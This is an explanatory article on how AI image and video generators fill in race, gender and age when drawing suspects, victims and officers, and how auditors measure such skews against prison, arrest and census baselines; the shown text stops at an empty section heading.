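# Demographic defaults in AI-generated depictions of crime and policing

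## What a demographic default is, and how a generator comes to cast a face

AI image and video generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a clip. Most prompts that mention a person don't specify race, gender or age, so the generator supplies them. A *demographic default* is the apparent race, skin tone, gender or age that the generator supplies in such cases. Researchers have studied these defaults mostly with prompts about occupations or people in general. A smaller part of that work covers crime and policing, where the default affects what a person shown as accused of a crime looks like.

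The prompt "a person suspected of a crime" doesn't specify what the person looks like, but a photorealistic picture has to show some of their appearance. Their skin must have some shade, most viewers will read the face as a man's or a woman's, and the person will look a certain age. A hood or a turned back hides some of this, but build, hair and hands still reveal a lot. Unless it returns no picture, the generator has to fill in details that the user left open.

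When a prompt doesn't specify race or gender, an image generator can heavily favour one group. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four prompts ("a person", "someone", "an individual", "a human being") 400 times each through two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Face-analysis software labelled more than 96% of the 3,200 faces white. Google's faces were 94% women, while OpenAI's were 71% men. Changing "a human being" to "someone" reduced the share of men in OpenAI's images from 99% to 28%. None of these prompts concerns crime, so the results don't show who would be depicted as a suspect, but they do suggest how lopsided a default can be and how much one word can change it.

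An early example for crime itself is the prompt "a person stealing", which did not mention race but produced dark-skinned features in a 2023 study cited in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same study, reported that stereotypes appeared whether or not a prompt mentioned demographics.

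### Defaults, requests and fakes

A default is a pattern across many pictures. Any one picture of a suspect has to show somebody, so a single picture can't establish a default, whether the suspect is Black or white. Researchers therefore use *audits*, which run fixed prompts many times and record the mix of people who appear. A *skew* is a difference between that mix and a stated *baseline*, the distribution with which the auditor compares the images, such as a prison population, a workforce or equal shares. The same set of pictures can be skewed against one baseline and not against another.

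A generated figure has no ancestry or view of its own identity, so it has no race in the ordinary sense. *Perceived race* is the race that a human or automated rater assigns to the figure, and perceived gender and age work the same way. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a note on its phrase "female image subject", and acknowledges that such labels reduce complex identities to a few categories. Measuring perception still makes sense, because someone looking at the picture can judge the figure only by how it appears.

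If a user types "a white man suspected of a crime", a picture of a white man is no evidence of a default, because the user requested that race and gender. But the prompt leaves the man's age open. Partial requests like this are common, and defaults fill in whatever the user leaves out. *Strike a POSE* (2026) asked four generators for men and women in various occupations without mentioning age. The women came out younger than the men in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that "a female civil engineer", which specifies only gender and job, often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

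A generator may also draw the stereotype when the user has asked for something else. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene in a neutral version, a version that asks for the stereotyped attribute and a version that asks for its opposite. Dai and colleagues tested the image model Qwen-Image most closely. In the scenes where all three of its neutral pictures followed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. The stereotype appeared in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man every time. The scenes were chosen because they had a default, so these figures apply to strong defaults and not to prompts in general. Even so, a viewer can't assume that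 the user asked for the person in the picture.

Demographic defaults are a different problem from deliberate fakes of real people, such as an image of a politician in handcuffs. The maker of a fake intends to depict a specific person, who is the victim, and the factual question is whether the arrest happened. A default requires no such intent, and the generated suspect may not resemble anyone in particular. Any harm falls on the group the figure seems to belong to.

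### From training pictures to the finished image

To build a generator, developers gather captioned pictures, connect a text encoder to an image or video model, train the model and then tune it further. When a user sends a request, the text usually passes through a prompt rewriter, then the encoder, then the image or video model. A safety filter may be applied at either end of this sequence. A demographic default can arise or change at any of these steps, from gathering the pictures to filtering the result.

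An image model first links words to faces through captioned pictures. If photographs with "suspect" in the caption mostly show one group, the model can learn that association, though what the large web collections contain is an empirical question. The wording of the captions also matters, and developers now often have a language model write them. The captioning instruction in *Lens* (2026), the report on one recent image model, specifies the main objects with attributes such as colour, texture and posture, the background, and the names of any celebrities or landmarks. It neither requires nor rules out mention of race, gender or age, so whether a caption reads "a man in handcuffs" or "a Black man in handcuffs" depends on the captioning model. If that model named race only for some groups, the image model would learn to associate "man" on its own with everyone else.

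The text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that steers the drawing. Smith and colleagues call the encoder the first entry point for bias, because if it places "doctor" close to "man", the gender of the person in the picture is partly determined before drawing starts. Researchers can test the encoder without generating pictures. The test labels in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, include "a photo of a suspicious person" beside labels such as "a photo of a black man" and "a photo of a white woman".

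In many newer systems a large language model does the encoding, under a standing instruction from the developer that users don't normally see, the *system prompt*. Park and colleagues write the process in two lines:

e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, f the encoder and e the embedding. The user writes only u. The image model g combines e with random noise ε to produce the image x, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run. When Park and colleagues removed s, the embeddings of neutral occupation prompts became less strongly associated with either gender. They also decoded embeddings back into words and found gendered terms that the prompt had not contained. The decoded text and the finished image agreed on demographics in 64% of cases. Some of that agreement could be chance, because there are few genders and age groups to match on, so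 the removal test is better evidence that part of the default exists before image generation begins.

The image model then starts from noise and gradually cleans it up into a picture that fits the embedding. The model fills in whatever the embedding leaves open from patterns in its training pictures, and it can exaggerate those patterns. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training data. They also suspect that the compressed format in which many models draw may lose detail in skin tones and facial features that were scarce in training, but they don't measure the effect. A video model must also keep the person looking the same from frame to frame.

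Developers then tune the model further. *SeFi-Image* (2026), another model report, lists in its contents pre-training, continual training, supervised fine-tuning, distillation (which makes the model faster) and reinforcement learning, in that order. For reinforcement learning, developers often use a *reward model*, a program that scores pictures for quality and is usually trained on people's choices between images. Abdel Magid and colleagues took pictures of people from particular groups, paired them with prompts that did not mention demographics, and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. After they did this with two widely used reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black subjects as white. They did not change the image model itself, so the experiment measures how optimizing for the scores shifts the pictures, not how a finished product behaves.

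Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, studied the same tendency during tuning. They found a strong imbalance towards white people in two collections of human preferences and in the reward models trained on them. They then tuned a video model with those reward models and compared its output before and after. Tuning shifted the gender mix towards the gender that each reward model scored higher. It also made the figures' apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent across a clip, which made stereotyped portrayals more convincing. The test scenes were everyday activities such as baking and running.

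*Prompt rewriting* means changing the user's prompt, usually with a language model, before the image is made. In *Qwen-Image-PE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a separate model that expands a short request into a long description while the image model stays frozen. They trained the rewriter to improve lighting, composition, layout and detail, and tested it on those qualities but not on who appears. But a long description of a suspect will very likely mention hair, a jacket and perhaps a stubbled jaw, so the rewriter partly decides who appears without anyone having thought about demographics.

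*Diversity injection* is prompt rewriting that adds demographic descriptors the user did not ask for. For example, "a person suspected of a crime" might become "a middle-aged Asian woman suspected of a crime". Developers normally do this to move the output towards a demographic mix they have chosen, called the *target distribution*. Smith and colleagues regard it as a superficial patch because it leaves the model's own associations unchanged.

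The safety filter blocks some prompts and some finished pictures, and blocked pictures aren't counted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image returned nothing for 21% of the neutral prompts that Dai and colleagues sent it, and most of those prompts came from their race, religion and profession sets. If a model draws 50 men and 50 women as crime victims, and the filter blocks 20 of the pictures of women because the scenes look too violent, the user receives 80 pictures, 63% of them of men.

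### Why the output does not reveal the cause

Suppose an auditor collects a thousand pictures of suspects and nine in ten show men. The cause could be the training photographs, a prompt rewriter that keeps adding "man", a reward model that scores pictures of men higher, or a filter that blocks pictures of women. The pictures would look much the same in each case. Two causes can also cancel out. If the image model is badly skewed but the rewriter pushes the other way, the mix may be even until someone switches the rewriter off.

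Balestri treats both products as black boxes, and the explanation offered for their opposite gender defaults is a guess. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male-heavy training data, while OpenAI's model may reflect the raw web more closely. That could well be right, but the 3,200 pictures can't confirm it.

Finding the cause of a default requires changing one part of the system while holding the others constant, as Park and colleagues did with the system prompt and Cai and colleagues did with tuning. Both teams had direct access to the models they studied. Users of commercial products can see less. OpenAI documents a field in which developers can read the revised prompt, while for its Imagen models Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* promises the rewritten text only when the original is under 30 words. If "young man" appears in the rewritten prompt and the user never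 typed it, the rewriter is at least one source. If it doesn't appear, the rewriter is ruled out, but any other part of the system could still be the source.

### Offender, victim and officer

Pictures of crime and policing have three main roles. The *offender* is the person shown as having committed a crime or being suspected of one, the *victim* is the person who suffers it, and the *officer* is the person who polices it. The offender role includes both suspects, who may be innocent, and convicts, who have had a trial. Pictures of the two can look alike, so the exact word in the prompt matters.

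The simplest way to study the roles is one at a time. *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures per prompt into a single face, using prompts that include "a felon", "an inmate", "a drug dealer", "a judge" and "a security guard". This method shows the default for each role, but it can't show what happens when two roles appear in the same picture, as they do in most pictures of an arrest or a robbery.

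If 100 pictures of a robbery each show one Black man and one white man, a count of everyone present comes out equal even if the Black man holds the knife in all 100. Counting offenders and victims separately would reveal that imbalance, but not who robs whom. If half the offenders and half the victims are Black and the rest are white, the set could show only robberies between men of different races or only robberies between men of the same race. A viewer would get quite different impressions of who threatens whom from those two sets.

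Pairing people in one image can also change the defaults. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator of the time, for people in male-stereotyped occupations, first alone and then beside someone in a female-stereotyped one. Their scores work out at about 35% men in the single portraits and 75% in the pairs. "Sheriff" was among the most skewed occupations. A developer who checked only the single portraits would have concluded that the model leaned towards women in these jobs. The study is old for this field and covers only gender, but it is a good reason to distrust single portraits that show no bias.

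*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models draw accidents such as a drowning, an apartment fire and a car crash, and recorded who was in danger and who stood nearest. When the prompt didn't specify demographics, light-skinned people made up 43% of the nearest bystanders but 27% of the people in danger. Pooling everyone in the pictures would have made that gap harder to see. The scenes include victims of a sort, but no offenders or police.

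Asking for an unusual pairing may not help either. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that models asked for a mouse chasing a cat tend to draw the cat chasing the mouse. The same models can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is surely just as rare in training data. They conclude that the failure comes less from the requested scene being rare than from the reverse scene being common. If training pictures of arrests mostly pair officers of one apparent race with suspects of another, a prompt for the reverse could fail in the same way. The study tested ten actions, including chasing, holding and carrying, but not arresting.

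## How audits measure a skew, and what they compare it with

Auditors word a prompt, generate pictures, rate the people in them, and compare each group's share with a baseline. Their choices at each step can change the result. For crime prompts, the choice of baseline is the most disputed.

### Prompts and pictures

Auditors change one word in a prompt and keep the rest constant so that they can trace any change in the people depicted to that word. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a front-facing photorealistic portrait of a person, varying only the emotion word. They collected 1,000 faces per model for each of six emotions and another 1,000 per model with no emotion word, for a total of 56,000. When the prompt named a negative emotion, the faces shifted towards white, middle-aged men. The emotion word is the likely cause, because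 nothing else in the prompt changed.

The wording an audit keeps constant across its prompts also affects the images. The prompts in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) asked for a neutral expression, a clean background and the style of an ID photo, which makes faces easier to rate. A crime audit that copied this wording would lose details such as an alley, a hood or a scowl, and "ID photo" next to "criminal" might well produce a mugshot.

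In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a model edited photographs to make people look innocent or criminal, and a classifier could tell the two sets apart about 97% of the time. But the model was adding booking placards and mugshot backgrounds to the criminal set, so a classifier could identify those pictures whatever the faces looked like. The researchers rewrote the prompt to forbid these additions. Under the original prompt, the model had also refused 79% of the requests that combined a Black identity with the criminal condition, compared with 17% for the innocent condition. An auditor who counts only finished pictures would miss those refusals.

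Audits can also lose faces after generation. Wei and colleagues discarded and replaced pictures in which their software found no face. They discarded the most pictures from fear prompts, because several models drew people with their hands over their faces. A crime audit that did the same would exclude masked burglars and suspects with their backs to the camera, and the remaining suspects may not be typical.

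### Human raters and classifiers

Race is the hardest attribute to rate. Mucher and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 pictures and compared the labels with those of a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people scored 0.79 with each other and an average of 0.72 with Gemini, so Gemini agreed with them only a little less than they agreed with each other. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three fell to 0.46 on a related version of kappa. Most of those disagreements were over whether a face was Hispanic or white, and Gemini tended to choose Hispanic for faces that the people called white.

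Other tests report much higher agreement. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of synthetic faces for research on pain, two raters' labels matched the intended race 93% and 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three automated classifiers on 1,832 generated faces. FairFace, a face-analysis program that many audits use, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified race correctly 95–96% of the time. The third, DeepFace, was correct 88% of the time.

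These scores probably overstate how reliable the raters are. The faces in the classifier test came from prompts that specified a race, and a generator asked for "an Asian woman" is likely to draw a face that most people would readily call Asian. The faces in an audit of defaults come from prompts that leave race open, and some of them will be ambiguous. Mucher and colleagues rated pictures of this kind, which may partly explain why their agreement was lower.

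In a study by Wei and colleagues, 19 human raters identified white, Black and Asian faces with 89–97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The team therefore merged those three groups into a category called "Others". That is sensible for a general audit, but it loses the count of Latino faces, which matters in an audit about crime in the United States, where nearly a quarter of prisoners are Hispanic. Age is also hard to classify. In the team's tests on real photographs, FairFace was 97% accurate on gender and 90% on race, but only 73% on age.

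A classifier that mistakes members of two groups for each other at the same rate will overcount the smaller group. Suppose a generator draws 95 white suspects and 5 Black suspects, and a classifier assigns one face in ten from each group to the other. It will count about 14 Black suspects, nearly three times the actual number.

### Why skin tone is not race

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of guessing at race. Typically, software finds the skin in the picture, averages its colour and assigns the result to a step on a skin-tone scale. The Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types and separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers the dark end better. Mucher and colleagues recorded lightness as a number from 0 (black) to 100 (white) instead of using steps.

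Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, prefer measuring skin tone to race because skin tone is visible in the picture, whereas nobody can reliably infer race from appearance alone. But Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Many crime pictures will show night streets or dim interview rooms, so unless the auditor corrects for the lighting, the audit will record suspects as darker than the same faces in an office.

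Counts by race and counts by skin tone also measure different things, because skin tone varies within a race and people of different races can have the same tone. In Mucher and colleagues' pictures, faces that Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 in Flux Schnell and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast. A count by race would treat all of these faces alike. A count of "darker-skinned" suspects can include Black, South Asian and Latino figures, so an auditor can't compare it with an official share of Black people and call the difference a skew.

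### Three formulas and a worked example

Let pᵢ be the share of generated people in group i and qᵢ the share of that group in the baseline. Auditors can then calculate:

Over-representation ratio = pᵢ / qᵢ

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Squared alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The ratio describes one group. A value of 1 means the group appears as often as in the baseline, and 2 means twice as often. Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance, and Nizam and Davis use squared alignment error. Both formulas add up the differences over all groups and equal 0 when the mix of groups matches the baseline.

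Suppose 100 pictures for the prompt "an inmate" show 60 people whom raters label Black, 20 white, 15 Hispanic and 5 from other groups. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) reports that 33% of sentenced prisoners in US state and federal prisons were Black, 31% white and 23% Hispanic, leaving 13% for other groups. The ratio of the Black share in the pictures to the Black share in prison is 0.60 / 0.33, or about 1.8. The absolute differences between the shares for the four groups are 0.27, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.08. Half their sum is the total variation distance, 0.27, which means that 27 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group for the mixes to match. The sum of the squared differences is 0.098.

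The same pictures show a different skew when compared with other baselines. One possible baseline is the population of local jails, which in 2023 was 36% Black, 47% white, 14% Hispanic and 3% other, according to official figures quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Race and Prisons*.

| Baseline for the same 100 pictures | Ratio for Black people | Total variation distance | Squared alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
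| Sentenced prisoners, 2023 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.098 |
| People in local jails, 2023 | 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.131 |
| Equal shares of four groups | 2.4 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The prison and jail baselines give the same distance but different squared errors, because nearly all the mismatch with the jail figures is in two groups, Black and white, and squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Neither measure depends on which group is overrepresented, so a set with far too many white inmates could score the same as one with far too many Black inmates.

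The ratio can also understate a skew toward a group that already makes up most of the baseline. Men make up 93% of US prisoners, so a generator that never draws a female inmate has a ratio of only 1.08 for men. The ratio for women is 0, which shows the skew more clearly.

### How many pictures are enough

A generator produces a different picture on every run, so any count is partly luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share that the generator would produce over a very large number of runs. With n pictures, an observed share p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

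[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 40 of 50 pictures show dark-skinned people, the confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If 4 of 4 do, it runs from about 51% to 100%. The second result is compatible with a generator that depicts dark-skinned people only slightly more than half the time, though it may look more striking on social media.

Whether 40 of 50 pictures counts as a skew depends on the baseline. The whole interval lies above a baseline of 43%, but it includes 69%, so the generator might match a baseline of 69%. With 240 of 300 pictures, the share is still 80%, but the interval is about 75% to 84%, which would rule out a match with 69% as well.

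Small samples also inflate total variation distance, because chance differences in either direction add to it. A generator that matched the prison shares in the worked example exactly would still score about 0.07 on average in samples of 100. Wei and colleagues, with 1,000 faces per condition, report 95% intervals less than 0.03 wide for almost all their distances. These intervals cover only random sampling error. A larger sample doesn't fix a misleading prompt or a classifier that keeps making the same mistake.

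### The rival baselines

People under arrest are suspects, and police forces record them in large numbers, so arrest figures seem the natural comparison for the prompt "a suspect". But an arrest reflects a decision by the police as well as anything the person did. If officers patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, or stop its members more often for the same behaviour, that group's share of arrests rises without any change in offending.

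Convictions suit a word like "felon" better, and the courts have removed some of the mistaken arrests. But people must come to the attention of the authorities before they can be convicted, so conviction figures reflect the skew of policing as well as the decisions of prosecutors. Trials can correct only some of this, because many defendants plead guilty. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*, 91% of the people serving federal sentences did so.

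Prison figures are detailed, regular and a direct match for "inmate". They reflect sentencing decisions as well as every earlier stage of the criminal justice process. They also give long sentences more weight, because someone who serves twenty years appears in about twenty annual counts, while someone who serves one year appears in about one. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), an audit of the image model Stable Diffusion, cites a finding that state prisons hold Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of white Americans, and attributes this in part to racial bias in policing and sentencing. "In part" is accurate because prison totals mix differences in offending with differences in enforcement, and no one can separate the two from the totals alone.

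Victim surveys don't rely on police records. In the US National Crime Victimization Survey, a sample of the public reports crimes against them, including what the offender looked like. Respondents give the offender's perceived race, which is also what raters assign to a generated face, so the survey is easier to compare with images than official records are. But victims can describe only offenders they saw. The survey can't cover murder, and it is little use for drug dealing or most fraud. Victims can also misremember, perhaps in the direction of a stereotype.

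The obvious baseline for pictures of victims is actual victims, and surveys include crimes that nobody reported. But "a crime victim" doesn't specify the crime, and the demographics of victims differ between burglary, murder and online fraud. For pictures of officers, the police workforce is a clear baseline that can be counted. However, it reflects past hiring, and a national average can be far from the makeup of the force in any one city.

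A general-population baseline needs no crime data. Its supporters argue that most people in every group are not criminals, so race should not affect who gets drawn as one. But the auditor has to pick a population. Wei and colleagues used the world population, which they estimated to be about 11% white. Almost any American image set would look skewed compared with that figure. A population baseline also implies that about half of the inmates a generator draws should be women, but few people would call a generator biased for drawing fewer.

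Equal shares are simpler still and don't build past injustice into the target, but the target depends on how the auditor divides people up, and adding or merging a category changes it. With four racial groups, each group's target is 25%. Nizam and Davis use the six Fitzpatrick skin types and set a default of 16.7% for each, though users can choose other targets.

Wei and colleagues also used a baseline that doesn't depend on official statistics: pictures the same model made from the prompt without an emotion word. A crime audit could likewise compare pictures of "a criminal" with pictures of "a person". This would isolate the effect of the crime word, and some of the classifier's errors would affect both sets equally. It wouldn't settle whether the demographic mix in either set is acceptable.

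The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to know. To find out whether a generator exaggerates a real pattern, the auditor should compare its output with the record that most closely matches the word in the prompt, and state that record's faults. If the concern is what viewers learn to associate with crime, output that matches prison records exactly can still be a problem. Mucher and colleagues make the same point about lawyers. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and a generator that reproduced that figure could still reinforce the stereotype.

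### What the official tables give for "inmate"

Even when an audit uses prisoners as its baseline, the skew it measures depends on which prison statistics it uses. Bloomberg found that more than 80% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "inmate" showed people with darker skin, and contrasted this with a prison population in which people of colour were less than half, citing the Federal Bureau of Prisons. But federal prisons hold only about 12% of US prisoners, and the Bureau reports race and ethnicity separately, on its *Inmate Race* page and another page for ethnicity.

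The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) shows the effect. It gives the race of 141,209 federal prisoners at the end of 2024: 79,836 white, 55,300 Black, 4,087 American Indian or Alaska Native, and 1,986 Asian or Pacific Islander. By this count, 43.5% are not white, which fits Bloomberg's "less than half". The report counts ethnicity separately and lists 39,717 prisoners, 28% of the total, as Hispanic. These prisoners are also counted by race, so the white total includes Hispanic prisoners recorded as white.

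If the white row includes every Hispanic prisoner, it also includes 40,119 non-Hispanic white prisoners, or 28% of the total. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts Hispanic prisoners as a separate group and reports that sentenced federal prisoners in September 2025 were 35% Black, 31% Hispanic, 30% white and 5% other. The two sources cover slightly different people, but 28% is close enough to 30% to suggest that most Hispanic federal prisoners are in the white row. Counting them separately raises the share of people of colour from 43.5% to about 70%.

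State prison data have a similar problem. Sabol, Johnson and Lynch (2024), in *The Measurement Divide*, compared two sources for 2016. Administrative records, some of which rely on what staff observed, listed 41% of prisoners as white and 16% as Hispanic. When interviewers asked prisoners their race and ethnicity, 31% identified as white and 21% as Hispanic.

The last column below shows the ratio each count would produce if people of colour appeared in exactly 80% of a set of pictures.

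| Who is in the count | White | People of colour | Ratio at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prisoners, 2024, by race alone | 56.5% | 43.5% | 1.84 |
| Sentenced federal prisoners, 2025, Hispanic separate | 30% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Sentenced state and federal prisoners, 2023, Hispanic separate | 31% | 69% | 1.16 |
| State prisoners, 2016, administrative records | 41% | 59% | 1.36 |
| State prisoners, 2016, self-reported | 31% | 69% | 1.16 |
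| People in local jails, 2023 | 47% | 53% | 1.51 |

"People of color" normally includes Hispanic people in American usage, and "inmate" doesn't specify a federal prison, so 69% is a better baseline for Bloomberg's comparison than "less than half". That makes the gap much smaller than the article implied. But Bloomberg measured skin tone, which it cautions doesn't equate to race, and none of these tables records skin tone. Many Hispanic prisoners probably have lighter Fitzpatrick skin types, so the true share of darker-skinned prisoners would be lower and the gap wider. Bloomberg's pictures are good evidence of a strong dark-skinned default for "inmate", but they can't establish how far that default exceeds the share of dark-skinned people in prison.

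### An audit that does not choose a fair mix

Mucher and colleagues propose a way to measure racial disparities without deciding what a fair mix would be. Their prompts describe a person by job, place or surname. These details, which they call *proxies*, don't mention race but correlate with it, and the US census publishes the racial make-up of each. They used 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames, generated 100 pictures per prompt from each of three models, and compared the pictures' race labels with the census figures.

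The average total variation distance was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. All three drew too few Black people relative to the census. Imagen fell below the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%, such as "a person from Baltimore". For surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, every model's images were close to the census.

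They also measured how much the faces within a group resembled one another, which counting faces by race doesn't measure. Black-labelled pictures were more alike than those of other groups in all three models. Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones, an advantage that a buyer would have missed by looking only at distance from the census.

The reason for using proxies is partly legal. Mucher and colleagues have in mind American public bodies, such as school districts, that want to check a generator before buying it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court described racial balancing, or adjusting numbers to mirror the surrounding community, as "patently unconstitutional". A public body that required a company to meet racial targets in its pictures might also be compelling speech, which the First Amendment restricts.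 But courts have long accepted proxies, such as ethnic names in employment cases and neighbourhoods in mortgage lending cases, as evidence of discrimination. Mucher and colleagues argue that classifying pictures to investigate a product differs from classifying people to hand out benefits, and that publishing the measurements is closer to disclosing facts than to demanding particular content.

They say only that such an audit is "arguably" permissible, and their argument concerns what governments may require. The constitutional ban on racial balancing that they cite doesn't stop a private developer from choosing a target distribution for its own generator.

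This method also depends on the choice of baseline. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that total variation distance assumes a desired distribution, and they use the US census. They point out that Stable Diffusion's many Asian faces would look less odd compared with the world population. They don't claim that a distance of zero would be fair. Their prompts don't cover crime. A version for "a person arrested in Baltimore" would need a racial breakdown of people arrested there, for which the police are the most obvious source.

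## Crime words and faces in the training data

Large web collections of training images don't record who appears in the pictures, so for years nobody could check at scale which faces accompany crime words in the captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added this information to a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The captions are mostly alt text, the description a website attaches to a picture for people who can't see it.

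### Labelling 200 million people

Object-detection software found 277 million people in the collection. The researchers dropped anyone whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels on its shorter side, because software could not judge gender reliably in smaller boxes. That left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

To label race, the researchers first gathered a million crops of people for each of seven groups, from images whose captions contained a related country or group name. They then used three vision-language models to predict each person's race or ethnicity, and kept only the crops where all three predictions matched the caption. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". Finally, they trained a classifier on these crops and used it to label everyone. It labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear".

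Two people checked 648 images. Their kappa with each other was 0.65, and the classifier's average kappa with them was 0.64. The classifier did about as well as a second human, but humans often disagree about who looks Latino, white or Middle Eastern. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), three crowd workers rated each person in part of Google's Conceptual Captions, another collection of web images. They agreed less, at 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

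Random labelling errors would mostly reduce the measured differences between groups, but errors that depend on the setting are more worrying. The crops include clothing, so the classifier may be more likely to label someone Middle Eastern if they wear a headscarf or combat dress, which would inflate that group's count in pictures of conflict.

### The crime-word test

Girrbach and colleagues compiled 63 crime words, including "felon", "gangster", "terrorist", "inmate", "bribery" and "phishing", and retrieved every image whose caption contained at least one of them. They discarded images in which gender or race was unclear or mixed. For each group, they calculated the relative change in its share compared with its share of all images (the over-representation ratio minus 1).

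Men's share rose by 57%. The table shows the change for each racial or ethnic group. Its last column, calculated from those changes, shows how likely images of each group are to have a crime word in their captions, relative to images of white people.

| Perceived group | Change in share | Likelihood of a crime word (white = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.9 |
| Black | +51% | 1.9 |
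| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.5 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.5 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.4 |
| White | −22% | 1.0 |
| East Asian | −22% | 1.0 |

These are relative changes, so they don't show which group appears most often. The collection has about four times as many boxes for white people as for Black people. If the same ratio holds for the images in the test, white people would still outnumber Black people by about two to one in the crime-captioned pictures, even after a 22% fall for white people and a 51% rise for Black people. Likewise, a group that makes up 2% of all images would reach only about 6% after a 206% rise.

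Men already make up about 55% of the boxes with a clear gender, so their share has little room to rise. A 57% increase would take it to about 86%. These figures also don't show how common crime captions are. If a group went from one crime caption per thousand images to three, that would be a 200% rise.

A bigger weakness for anyone interested in offenders is that the test measures who appears in images with crime words in their captions, whether or not those people are criminals. "Arrest" can accompany a photograph of a police officer, "prosecution" a lawyer and "homicide" a victim. "Battery" is on the list as a crime against persons, but many captions with that word probably advertise phones or cars. The researchers also dropped images of mixed groups, so a photograph of a white officer leading away a Black suspect would not count.

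### From captions to model output

The same study offers some evidence that models learn such patterns, but only for gender. For thousands of words for jobs, roles and traits, Girrbach and colleagues compared how often each word accompanied women in the captions with how strongly models linked it to women. A straight-line fit explained 60–70% of the variation in CLIP and about 64% in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The data therefore predicted fairly well which words would lean male or female, but nobody changed the data to see what would happen, so these figures don't show how much of the models' bias came from it.

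They called their results for race inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. Even for gender, how far a crime word leaned in the captions only weakly predicted how far it leaned in CLIP, though nearly all of the 59 crime words they could test leaned male in both.

A study by Birhane and colleagues (2024), summarised by Girrbach and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether models associate race with crime. It covered 14 CLIP-style models trained on either 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. With the larger dataset, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while some smaller models became less likely to do so. These models don't generate images, but the mixed results are a good reason not to infer a generator's output directly from its training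 data.

Scarcity alone can't explain the pattern either. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in image generators, argues that if the only problem were too few pictures of Black people, models would underrepresent them in every context. Instead, the tested models leaned towards stereotypes, which suggests that the associations in the data matter as well as the number of pictures. LAION-400M fits this explanation, since Black people make up a small share of the collection but a larger share of its crime-captioned pictures.

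### Why the output can differ from the data

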